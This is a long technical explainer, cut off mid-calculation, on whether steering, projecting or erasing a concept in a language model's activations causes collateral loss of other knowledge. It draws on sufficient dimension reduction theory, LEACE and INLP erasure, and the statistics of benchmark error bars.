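# Does reshaping a model's representations around one behavior damage its other knowledge?

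## What does it mean to reshape a representation, and what would count as damage?

A large language model processes text by passing long vectors of numbers, called activations or representations, through a stack of layers. These vectors hold the intermediate results of the computation, such as what a word means in its context, which facts bear on it, and what kind of reply is coming. Researchers can often identify a single behavioral property, or attribute, such as honesty or refusal, in the activations, and can change the model's behavior by changing the activations directly. This is called activation engineering or representation engineering. According to Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, these methods are appealing because they usually need less data than conventional fine-tuning and many of them leave the model's weights unchanged.

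An edit aimed at honesty changes vectors that also encode everything else the model has learned, including geography, grammar and arithmetic. It may therefore cause collateral loss, an unintended drop in knowledge or ability. How likely that is depends on how someone changes the activations and on what "damage" means, because the usual measurements combine several different things.

### Activations, directions and steering vectors

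A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector. In Llama 2 7B, an open model common in this research, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some normalization steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

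h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

This running sum is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the model's components can pass information across layers and positions only through this stream. So if someone deletes a piece of information from the stream at every position, later layers can use it only if they can rebuild it from what remains.

Many attributes seem to correspond to a direction in this space: the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the attribute is present. The usual recipe for finding one compares contrasting examples. One of Braun's attributes is myopic reward, a preference for a small payment now over a larger one later. A prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The experimenter runs the model on it twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, records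 the activation at the answer letter both times, and subtracts. Braun averages 250 such subtractions at one middle layer to get the difference-in-means direction:

v = mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples

Any average difference between the two sets ends up in v, whether or not it is wanted. If the impatient answer were always labeled B, v would also contain the difference between the letters.

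A vector v is a steering vector when it is added to a running model's activations. It also works as a detector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of v with the activation. A probe is a small classifier trained only for detection. A linear probe learns its own direction from labeled activations by minimizing classification error.

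The hypothesis that directions are the right unit has a weak form (some concepts have a direction) and a strong form (all do). Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form and substantial counterevidence to the strong one. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. A second hypothesis, superposition, is that models encode more features than they have dimensions. If so, the features cannot all be at right angles to one another, which is one reason to expect collateral loss. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.2, pushing an activation five units along one also moves it one unit along the other.

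### Four different operations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, criticize surveys of the field for often failing to distinguish diagnostic tools from interventions. The distinction matters here because a diagnostic doesn't change the model and so can't damage it.

Take a projection beside the model. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, copied activations out of BERT, an early transformer with 768-dimensional vectors, and looked for the smallest projection from which a classifier could still tell a word's part of speech, within five points of the best achievable accuracy. Between 4 and 10 dimensions were enough, depending on the layer. The projection threw away about 99% of the dimensions, and BERT's outputs did not change at all, because the projection acted on a copy. The only possible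 damage is to the copy: nobody should expect to recover a city's name from a ten-dimensional summary of part of speech. (Whether the summary keeps everything about its own attribute is a separate matter, which statisticians call sufficiency.)

By contrast, a projection in the model's forward path changes what the model computes. The model passes h′ = Ph to the next layer in place of h, where P is the projection matrix, so later layers receive only what P keeps. If P keeps ten dimensions, there is little reason to expect the model to still work. If P keeps nearly all of them, the effect can be narrow. Hernandez and Andreas also found linear transformations of BERT's last layer that specifically impaired its handling of agreement between nouns and verbs. Concept-erasure methods such as LEACE look for the smallest edit that hides an attribute from every linear classifier. For a forward-path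 projection, damage is the loss of any other information that was in the discarded part and that later layers cannot rebuild.

Activation steering usually means adding a direction v to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. This shifts every activation by the same amount, so the differences between activations are preserved, and a probe retrained at that layer would do as well as before. However, the shifted activations may fall outside the range that later layers were trained on, which is one of Braun's hypotheses for why strong steering degrades text. People use the same tools to remove a direction, which, unlike adding one, erases information. If v has length one, the edit h′ = h − (h·v)v sets the component along v to zero, leaving 4,095 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional activation. Both edits affect the model only while they are switched on.

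Changes made by training the weights can't be switched off, except by reloading the old weights. This training aims to make an attribute easier to separate or harder for the model to express. One example is unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes activations on the unwanted material away from their old values while preserving performance on material the developer wants to retain. The model uses the new weights for every prompt, so training can damage any knowledge that the retained material didn't cover. Probes fitted to the old activations may also measure the new ones inaccurately.

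### Gone, unused or garbled

Suppose a model could name the capital of Australia before an edit and cannot afterwards. Perhaps the layer no longer holds the information. Testing this requires a probe refitted to the changed model, since an old probe can fail merely because the information has moved. Rupa (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, reports a case in which raw probe accuracy fell below chance while the classes stayed separable. An auditor who looked only at the accuracy would wrongly conclude that the information had been erased, when flipping the answers of a two-way classifier that is reliably wrong makes it reliably right. Even a refitted probe can only show that probes of its type cannot find the information. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the unlearning method RMU looked robust under linear probes but showed severe leakage when they used a decoder that generates free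 text from intermediate layers.

The information may instead still be there, with nothing downstream using it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that information can remain in a model's final activation without affecting the output at all. The model's last step multiplies that activation by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if moving the activation along some direction does only that, information along that direction never affects the output. One of their test questions asks for the year of a stag party. A Llama 2 7B model that has undergone unlearning answers 2004, while a probe on its layer 28 produces the correct answer, 2005.

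Training can cause the same thing by accident. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the new training, the model scored about 96%. The retraining didn't include the facts in the test half, so the model must have kept them throughout.

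*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar collapse to a shift of all the old representations along one common direction, which left their positions relative to one another mostly intact. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse in a small transformer. In the paper's simplified model, normalization hides the old knowledge further because the network rescales each activation to a fixed length, so a long common vector shrinks the part specific to each fact. A shift as long as the original activation, and at right angles to it, cuts that part to about 71% of its former size. A steering vector is also a common shift, so steering may have a similar effect, though Palit and colleagues studied only fine-tuning.

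The remaining possibility is that the model keeps its knowledge but its output is garbled. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes steered models whose MMLU scores collapsed because they produced fragments of web addresses. Such scores don't show whether the knowledge survived. Checking that would require examining the activations or the probabilities the model gives to each answer option.

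### What the standard tests can miss

Most studies of collateral loss rely on a handful of benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses it to check whether steering disrupts factual knowledge. To answer correctly, the model only has to rank the right option above a few others at a single output position. A small disturbance there can sharply lower the score even when the knowledge is intact, as Reisizadeh and colleagues point out. The score can also stay high after knowledge is damaged, since recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. TriviaQA tests recall by having the model write the answer to a trivia question, which a program compares with a list of accepted strings. This detects losses that multiple choice hides, but it can also mark a correct answer wrong for its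 wording.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps, so one early mistake makes the final answer wrong. This makes the benchmark sensitive to damage, but a lower score is hard to interpret because it may come from worse reasoning, worse arithmetic, or an answer in a form that the scoring program fails to extract.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so it doesn't require a question set. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) computes it over 32,768 tokens per model, far more data points than most question sets offer. But because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, losing rare facts barely changes it. If one token in a hundred depends on specialist knowledge and the log-probability of each such token drops by 1, perplexity rises by only 1%.

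For open-ended text, researchers often use another language model to grade the result. The judge in *AXBENCH* gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. None of the three measures truth, so a fluent but false answer can score well. Raj, who also uses a model as judge, acknowledges that nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

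### How small a loss can a benchmark detect?

Raj's MMLU test sets have 1,500 questions each. Suppose a model gets 65% of them right. The formula that Miller (2024) gives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for right-or-wrong scores puts the standard error at

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1500) ≈ 0.0123

or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs 2.4 points either way. To compare two such scores as if they came from separate exams, one combines both errors, which gives 1.7 points, and the gap has to exceed about 3.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A one-point loss, which is 15 questions, is nowhere near that.

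Pairing helps a great deal because the edited and unedited models answer the same questions and agree on most of them. Only the questions whose result flips add noise. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the net loss is one point with a standard error of 0.33, so the loss is clearly real. If 45 answers go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the net loss is still one point, but the standard error is 0.58 and the 95% interval just includes zero.

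The same arithmetic can make a harmless edit look harmful. Raj accepts a steering setting only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is no more than a fixed allowance below zero. With an allowance of one point, a setting that makes 35 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right fails, even though measured accuracy doesn't change. Raj concedes that failures at this strictest allowance may partly reflect sample size.

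These figures assume that questions are independent and each is answered once. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, Miller finds that the true standard error can be three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Sampling answers at random adds more noise, which repeated runs can average away. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Raj's GSM8K check uses 64 questions, and at 75% accuracy an unpaired comparison of that size could miss a loss of more than ten points.

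## What does a projection that separates one attribute keep, and what does it discard?

Hernandez and Andreas accepted a projection of BERT's activations if a classifier using it came within five points of the best achievable accuracy on part of speech. The projection may therefore have discarded some information about part of speech along with everything else. Statisticians set a stricter standard in sufficient dimension reduction (SDR), a family of methods for finding a low-dimensional projection that keeps all the information in the data about one chosen response. The field goes back to Li's *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (1991). Li and his successors analyzed ordinary regression data, so what follows about language models is an inference from their theorems.

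### Sufficiency is about one variable

Let X be an activation and Y a yes/no label for an attribute, say 1 for honest and 0 for dishonest. A projection P is sufficient for Y if

Y ⊥ X | PX

which reads "Y is independent of X, given PX." Once you know the projected activation, the rest of the activation doesn't help you predict the label. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, give an equivalent condition in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A sufficient projection has as much mutual information with Y as the full activation does.

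*A Two-Stage Dimension Reduction Method for Induced Responses and Its Applications* (Hung, 2012) points out that keeping the whole activation is trivially sufficient. Sufficiency alone therefore doesn't require discarding anything. We discard parts of the activation because we want the smallest sufficient projection. The candidate is the intersection of all subspaces whose projections are sufficient. If projecting onto this intersection is still sufficient, which it is under mild conditions, the intersection is the central subspace. The conditions can fail when coordinates are redundant. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, either coordinate is sufficient, but the two axes meet only at the origin, and projecting onto the origin keeps nothing.

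The definition does not involve any other variable W, such as which city the text is about. Processing X can't create information about W, so PX has at most as much of it as X did, and may have none. For example, if the activations contain no information about honesty, the central subspace is the origin, and a projection that turns every activation into zeros is sufficient for honesty even though it removes all information about W.

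When Li describes reducing the dimension "without losing any information," he means information about the response. The same is true of a nearly identical phrase in the abstract of *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (Cook and Lee, 1999). Without that qualification, a reader could easily take "sufficient" to mean that nothing is lost.

A projection that separates one attribute can also discard details of that attribute. Hung gives the example of a heart-rhythm dataset whose response has 16 values, one for a normal rhythm and 15 for different types of arrhythmia. Someone screening a population may only want to know whether a person has any arrhythmia. The central subspace for that yes/no question always lies inside the one for the full response, and it can be smaller. In another of Hung's examples, three different directions govern the risk of death in three successive periods.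 If the label is "died by time t," one direction is sufficient when t falls in the first period, but all three are needed once t reaches the last. Similarly, a projection that is sufficient for predicting whether a model refuses need not preserve information about why it refuses.

### Why a yes/no label gives one direction

Li's method, sliced inverse regression (SIR), reverses the usual regression by estimating how the average activation varies with the label. This is easier than predicting the label from thousands of coordinates at once, because it only takes one average per coordinate per class.

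The procedure first standardizes the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance one. It then divides the data into slices by the value of Y. With a yes/no label, each class is a slice. Next, it averages the standardized activations z in each slice and finds the main directions along which these averages vary. Finally, it converts those directions back to the original coordinates.

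Cook and Weisberg (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, a published comment on Li's article of the same title, give a short argument for why this works. Let P now be the projection onto the central subspace of the standardized data. Then

E(z | Y) = E[ E(z | Pz, Y) | Y ] = E[ E(z | Pz) | Y ]

The second step uses sufficiency, which means that once Pz is known, the label gives no further information about z. Suppose also that E(z | Pz) = Pz, meaning that the average activation at a given position in the central subspace has no component outside it. Then the right-hand side equals P times the class average, so the class average lies in the central subspace.

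Standardized data average to zero overall. If there are only two classes, their averages must therefore sit on opposite sides of the origin, on a single line. SIR can find at most one direction, however many the central subspace has. In the original coordinates it is

β = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and C is the covariance matrix. This is Fisher's linear discriminant. (Using the overall covariance or the average covariance within classes changes only the length of β.) It generally differs from the difference-in-means direction used for steering, which is μ₁ − μ₀ without the C⁻¹.

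One direction is enough if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. In that case, the quadratic terms in the two log-densities cancel, leaving

log [ P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) ] = βᵀx + constant

The probability of the label depends on x only through βᵀx, as sufficiency requires. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that its method, which makes no assumption about covariances, also stops after one direction in this case and returns the same discriminant.

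Reducing a response to a yes/no label loses precision as well as directions. Hung simulated a response that depended on three coordinates with weights 1, 2 and 0, using 300 observations and fixing the first weight at 1. SIR estimated the second weight with a standard error of 0.071 from the original response and 0.261 from a yes/no version split at the median. Standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the yes/no version would need about thirteen times as much data to match the original's precision.

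### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x1 and x2, and the attribute is honesty. The two classes, honest and dishonest, are Gaussian and equally common. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in x1. The sign of x2 encodes an unrelated fact, such as whether the capital under discussion is Canberra or Vienna.

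Inverting the covariance matrix and multiplying by the difference in means gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.6), so the sufficient projection is

u = x1 − 0.6·x2

It may seem odd that x2 appears here, because on its own x2 is useless for detecting honesty. But x2 shares some of its random variation with x1, and subtracting 0.6·x2 cancels the shared part. The variance of u within a class is

1 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

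so its standard deviation is 0.8, while the class means still differ by 2. The best cutoff is halfway between the means, 1.25 standard deviations from each, and a normal variable falls on the correct side of such a cutoff 89.4% of the time. With x1 alone the cutoff is only 1 standard deviation away, and accuracy is 84.1%.

No information about x2 remains in u. Within a class, their covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. Since x2 has the same distribution in both classes, u and x2 are also independent overall.

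| What is kept | Accuracy on the attribute | Share of the variance in x2 that it predicts linearly |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 89.4% | 100% |
| x1 only | 84.1% | 18% |
| u = x1 − 0.6·x2 | 89.4% | 0% |
| x2 only | 50% | 100% |

So the sufficient projection, u, keeps all the information about honesty and none about the capital. It detects honesty better than x1, which retains some information about the capital, because it removes the variation due to x2.

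The result also holds for longer activations under the same Gaussian assumptions. The within-class covariance between any linear readout wᵀx and the sufficient projection βᵀx is wᵀCβ, where C is the within-class covariance matrix. Since Cβ = μ₁ − μ₀, this equals the difference between the readout's two class means. A readout with the same mean in both classes is therefore independent of the projection. In a 4,096-dimensional activation, these readouts form a 4,095-dimensional space. The projection may still carry information about a fact whose average differs between the classes, for example if most of the honest examples happened to be about Australia.

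The example also shows a weakness of scoring activations by their dot product with the difference in means, as *AXBENCH* does. The difference in means is (2, 0), so the score depends only on x1 and accuracy is 84%. The two directions are the same only when multiplying by C⁻¹ doesn't rotate the difference in means, for instance when activations within a class vary equally and independently in every direction.

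### Classes that differ in their spread

The discriminant depends only on the class means. If honest answers all lie close to some typical value on one coordinate, while dishonest ones stray from it equally in both directions, the two means are identical and SIR cannot detect the difference. Li recognized that the slice averages can all be zero when the response depends on a coordinate symmetrically, and he suggested also looking at the covariance within each slice.

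Cook and Weisberg turned this into a method, sliced average variance estimation (SAVE). Assume that the standardized data z are Gaussian, and as before let P project onto the central subspace. Let Q = I − P project onto everything outside it. Outside the central subspace the label makes no difference, so the variance there stays at 1 in every slice. It follows that

I − var(z | Y) = P [ I − var(z | Y) ] P

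A slice's covariance matrix can differ from the identity only within the central subspace. SAVE squares these differences, averages them over the slices, and takes the leading directions of the result.

The squaring is necessary because departures in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. Suppose one coordinate has variance 0.5 in the honest class and 1.5 in the dishonest class, with equal class sizes and means of zero. The variances differ from 1 by −0.5 and +0.5, which average to zero, but both squares are 0.25, so SAVE finds the coordinate. A detector that scores activations by their value on this coordinate would rank a random honest example above a random dishonest one exactly half the time. It would do better if it squared the value first.

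Cook and Weisberg tested SIR and SAVE on samples of 120 points. They computed the response by adding a constant to a fixed combination of two Gaussian coordinates and squaring the sum. When the constant was zero, the dependence was symmetric. SIR's direction was then 87.8 degrees from the true one, or nearly perpendicular to it, while SAVE's was off by 0.7 degrees. When the constant was 100, the dependence was close to linear, and SIR did slightly better, with an error of 0.03 degrees against SAVE's 0.27. Each comparison used a single sample, so the small differences mean little, but the theory does predict SIR's failure when the constant is zero.

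For a yes/no label, SAVE's directions include the one from the difference in means and those from the difference in covariances. Hung, citing Cook and Lee, therefore calls it more comprehensive than SIR. SAVE isn't necessarily the better choice in practice, though. Yu, Dong and Zhu (2014), in *Trace Pursuit*, describe the methods as complementary, with SIR working better when the classes differ in location and SAVE when they differ in scale.

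When two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms in the log-odds no longer cancel, so one direction is usually not enough to capture the attribute. The number needed can be as high as the rank of the difference between the covariance matrices, plus one. A monitor that uses a single linear probe can therefore miss part of the attribute, including a part that remains after an edit has made the class means equal.

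### Would a model's activations meet the conditions?

The derivations above rely on assumptions about how the data are distributed. The linearity condition requires that, given an activation's position in the central subspace, the average of every other coordinate be a linear function of that position. SAVE also needs the constant-variance condition, which requires that the spread of the other coordinates not depend on that position. Gaussian data satisfy both conditions. The derivations also assume coverage, or exhaustiveness, which means that the averages or covariances are enough to recover the entire central subspace.

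A curved relationship between coordinates breaks linearity. Cook and Weisberg considered the case x2 = x1² plus a little noise, with a response equal to x1. The central subspace is just the x1 axis, but SIR also returns a second direction, along x2, that looks about as strong. With a yes/no label, SIR can return only one direction, so the error tilts that direction. If x1 is a standard normal variable and the attribute is present whenever x1 is above 1, then in the limit of no noise SIR returns x1 + 0.5·x2. This direction includes the irrelevant coordinate x2 and isn't sufficient for the attribute.

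Cook and Weisberg note that linearity holds for every possible subspace only if the data are elliptically symmetric, meaning that contours of equal density are ellipsoids. Activations drawn from a mixture of code, French and arithmetic would probably violate this requirement by forming clusters. But SIR needs linearity only for the actual central subspace. In the two-coordinate example, the data form two humps, so they are not elliptical, yet linearity holds because, given u, the average of x2 is always 0 and the average of x1 is always u. The variances given u are also constant.

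Li cites a result by Diaconis and Freedman that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to normal. Zhu, Miao and Peng (2006) use a related theorem to argue that SIR can work well in high dimensions because linearity then holds approximately. Activations with 4,096 entries are high-dimensional, but attribute directions may not be typical projections. Researchers choose them because the data have some structure along them, so a theorem about typical projections is least reassuring there.

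Li, Zha and Chiaromonte (2004) observe in *Linear Contour Learning* that nobody can test for linearity along the central subspace before estimating that subspace, and that when linearity fails, the estimated directions may lie outside the subspace even with unlimited data. They suggest checking scatterplots of the predictors for curved patterns, but acknowledge that this becomes cumbersome with many predictors. Linearity seems plausible as an approximation for a narrow, uniform set of prompts, and constant variance somewhat less so. A broad mixture of text is likely to violate both.

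Coverage is the most doubtful of the three. With a yes/no label, SIR lacks it whenever the central subspace has more than one dimension. SAVE can fail too. Suppose a coordinate is always exactly +1 or −1 in one class, with equal probability, and follows a standard normal distribution in the other. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither method detects a difference, although checking whether the value is exactly ±1 would separate the classes almost perfectly. *Sufficient dimension reduction for classification using principal optimal transport direction* (2020) gives a less artificial example with ten coordinates and 300 points per class, in which the label depends on two coordinates and neither SIR nor SAVE recovers them.

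A set of 250 contrasting pairs, like Braun's, also gives too few activations to compute the discriminant directly. The covariance matrix estimated from its 500 activations has rank 499 at most, so in 4,096 dimensions it lacks the inverse that the discriminant's formula requires. A common fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. As the constant grows, the result moves from the discriminant toward the plain difference in means. In the two-coordinate example, this lowers accuracy from 89% toward 84%.

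Other methods need weaker assumptions. In *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Cook and Forzani (2008) estimate the central subspace by maximum likelihood, assuming the data are Gaussian within each class. Their estimator seems fairly robust when the data aren't Gaussian. In *Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on an Ensemble of Minimum Average Variance Estimators*, Yin and Li (2011) recover the entire central subspace without restrictive conditions on the predictors. But they fit the response locally, in small regions of the data, and Ker-Chau Li warned in 1991 that the number of observations needed for local fitting grows exponentially with the dimension.

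All of these failures affect what the projection keeps. If the conditions don't hold, a direction thought to be sufficient may miss part of the attribute. The failures don't protect other knowledge, because projecting onto any one direction still drops the other 4,095.

### Nonlinear summaries, and naming what to ignore

Sufficiency does not require a linear projection. Nonlinear SDR replaces PX with a function φ(X) such that Y ⊥ X | φ(X). Ghojogh and colleagues survey versions that use neural networks and versions that use kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity between data points.

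For a yes/no label, the probability P(Y=1 | X) is always a sufficient summary, and it is a single number. Once it is known, no other feature of the activation helps predict the label. This is true whatever shape the classes have, including the ±1 case where both SIR and SAVE failed. Allowing nonlinear functions can therefore remove the need for several directions, but the summary becomes, if anything, more specialized, because two activations with the same probability of honesty get the same value however else they differ.

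Machine learning has its own methods for supervised dimensionality reduction, which do not always aim for sufficiency. Luo (2026), in *Supervised Laplacian embedding*, notes that the two literatures have developed largely in isolation and gives an example in which two equally common Gaussian classes have means that differ by 3 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the first coordinate is sufficient. An earlier machine-learning method instead returns 0.52 times the first coordinate plus 0.85 times the second, because of how it normalizes the data. By the same calculation as before, this lowers the best possible accuracy from 93% to 78%, so the projection still separates the classes reasonably well but is far from sufficient.

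What if someone cares about a second variable? Globerson, Chechik and Tishby (2003), in *Sufficient Dimensionality Reduction with Irrelevance Statistics*, address one version of this. They start with a main dataset containing the relevant variable Y⁺ and an additional dataset containing an irrelevant one, Y⁻. To extract features of writing style, for instance, Y⁺ could be a set of documents in different styles and Y⁻ a set in the same style about different subjects. They then look for features φ that maximize

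I_M(φ, main data) − λ · I_M(φ, irrelevance data)

Here I_M is the information that can be attributed to the average values of the features. It is the smallest mutual information among all joint distributions with the same feature averages for each value of Y and the same overall frequencies. The parameter λ sets how strongly to penalize information about the irrelevant variable. In a synthetic test with two conflicting patterns in the main data, the method extracted the stronger pattern when λ was 0. When λ was 1 and irrelevance data marked that pattern as unwanted, it extracted the weaker one.

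Their method deliberately discards other information, which leaves the features with less information about the relevant variable than they would have with λ = 0. This trade-off would not arise in the two-coordinate example, because u is already independent of x2. It arises when the same features are informative about both variables.

Protecting a second variable requires including it in the response. Yin and Li's definition of the central subspace allows this because Y can be a vector. In the two-coordinate example, a projection that is sufficient for both honesty and x2 must keep both coordinates, so it achieves no reduction. The guarantee can cover every kind of knowledge that someone can name and measure, but each addition may require more dimensions, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything left out of the response.

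### It depends on where the projection is applied

A probe that computes u from a copy of the activation does not change the model's own x1 and x2. If a monitor stores only u to save space, its records can't be used later to answer other questions about the activation, but the model still has both x1 and x2 to work with.

The same calculation in the forward path would be destructive. Suppose the model replaces each activation with its orthogonal projection onto the direction (1, −0.6). The new second coordinate is

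x2′ = −0.6u / 1.36 ≈ −0.44u

A later layer that uses the sign of this coordinate to choose between Canberra and Vienna still receives a number, but that number now depends on honesty and is independent of the original fact. In the honest class, u is positive 89% of the time, so the layer would almost always choose the city associated with a negative sign. Retraining the later layers wouldn't help, since the new coordinate contains no information about the capital. They could recover the fact only from somewhere else, such as another token position.

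This is the extreme case in which the projection keeps only the central subspace. Most edits in practice are closer to the opposite, removing one direction and keeping the rest. The sufficiency theorems don't quantify the resulting loss, but we can work it out using the same two coordinates, as erasure shows. Adding a steering vector isn't a projection and discards nothing at that layer, so these theorems don't apply to any damage it causes.

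SDR takes the joint distribution of X and Y as given, but training changes the distribution of X by updating the weights. A projection that was sufficient before training may therefore not be sufficient afterward, and a large central subspace may become a small one. The theory allows training to separate honest from dishonest activations while leaving x2 unchanged, or to reduce every activation to little more than its class, which contrastive training can sometimes do. The outcome depends on the training objective and the data, including whether anything in them favors keeping x2.

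## What has to be lost when an attribute is erased?

A sufficient projection keeps only the part of an activation that predicts an attribute. Concept erasure instead removes that part so that classifiers can't detect the attribute, and aims to leave the rest unchanged. Anything else the model stores in the erased part is lost too. A theorem gives the minimum that must be removed to hide an attribute from linear classifiers, which is one dimension for a yes/no attribute.

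### The condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A constant guess ignores the activation, for instance by giving every input a 60% chance of being honest. The condition is equivalent to every coordinate of the activation having zero covariance with the label. The result holds for any convex loss function, such as cross-entropy, the standard one for training classifiers.

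One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality: under a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is at least the loss of their average. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase the loss. If the class means are all equal, this replacement turns the predictor into a constant guess, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. The other half shows that if the means differ, making the best constant guess vary slightly along the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess wasn't optimal.

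The theorem applies to a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is −1 for two-thirds of honest examples and +2 for the rest, with the signs reversed for dishonest ones. Both means are zero, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy makes the same prediction for every example. The rule "negative means honest" is still right two-thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about rankings. When the means are equal, the linear score that training would find is uninformative, but other linear scores can still be informative.

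If an edit has the form r(x) = Px + b, the covariance of the edited activation with the label is P times the original covariance. The edit therefore erases the attribute exactly when P sends the original covariance to zero. For a yes/no label, that covariance is a multiple of μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the class means, so P only has to remove that one direction. For a label with k values, P has to remove at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT removed 17 of its 768 dimensions.

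Like LEACE, SIR uses only class averages. LEACE therefore removes the same signal that SIR finds, and both methods miss classes that differ only in their spread.

### The smallest edit that works

Many matrices satisfy the condition, including the one that turns every activation into zeros. LEACE chooses the edit with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by W standardizes the activations, as SIR does. Q then picks out the direction that still covaries with the label, W⁺ converts the result back to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from x. Because coordinates are usually correlated, whitening lets LEACE fill in the part of what it removes that the remaining coordinates can predict.

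For a yes/no label, writing δ for μ₁ − μ₀ and β for C⁻¹δ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · βᵀ(x − μ) / βᵀδ

So LEACE measures the activation along β, the discriminant that SIR returns, and subtracts along δ, the difference in means used for steering.

If a readout wᵀx has the same mean in both classes, then wᵀδ = 0, and this form gives wᵀr(x) = wᵀx. LEACE therefore leaves the readout unchanged for every activation, without any Gaussian assumption. Under the Gaussian assumptions of the previous section, the sufficient projection kept no information about any such readout.

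The guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the edit. On new data, the class means differ slightly. The squared difference, in whitened coordinates, grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, as He and colleagues show.

### Erasure in the two-coordinate example

In the example from the previous section, the class means are (±1, 0), the coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.6 within each class, and the sign of x2 encodes the capital. Here δ = (2, 0) and β is proportional to (1, −0.6), so LEACE subtracts x1 − 0.6·x2 from the first coordinate and nothing from the second:

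r(x1, x2) = (0.6·x2, x2)

The edit leaves the capital intact. It replaces x1 with 0.6·x2, the best linear prediction of x1 from x2, and so removes u = x1 − 0.6·x2, which the sufficient projection kept.

The variance of u is 1.64. The gap between the class means accounts for 1 of this, and the other 0.64 is variation within each class, which is unrelated to honesty. If that variation encodes something else, such as whether the text is formal, LEACE erases that information along with the attribute. The collateral loss in this example is 64% of the within-class variance of x1.

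Setting x1 to zero would destroy the same information but change the activation more than LEACE does, by a mean square of 2 instead of 1.64. The difference matters for later layers that still read x1, because LEACE replaces x1 with an estimate of its value instead of zero.

The loss of 0.64 occurs because the edit is made without the class label of each activation. *LEACE* also derives a version that uses the true labels. For a yes/no attribute, this version shifts both classes to the same mean and leaves all the variation within each class unchanged. However, the true labels aren't available in a running model.

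### Removing the classifier's direction instead

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class. With a yes/no attribute, each round removes one dimension.

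In the two-coordinate example, the first classifier finds the direction (1, −0.6). Removing it leaves one coordinate, t = 0.6·x1 + x2. Its class means are ±0.6 and its within-class variance is

0.36 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.08

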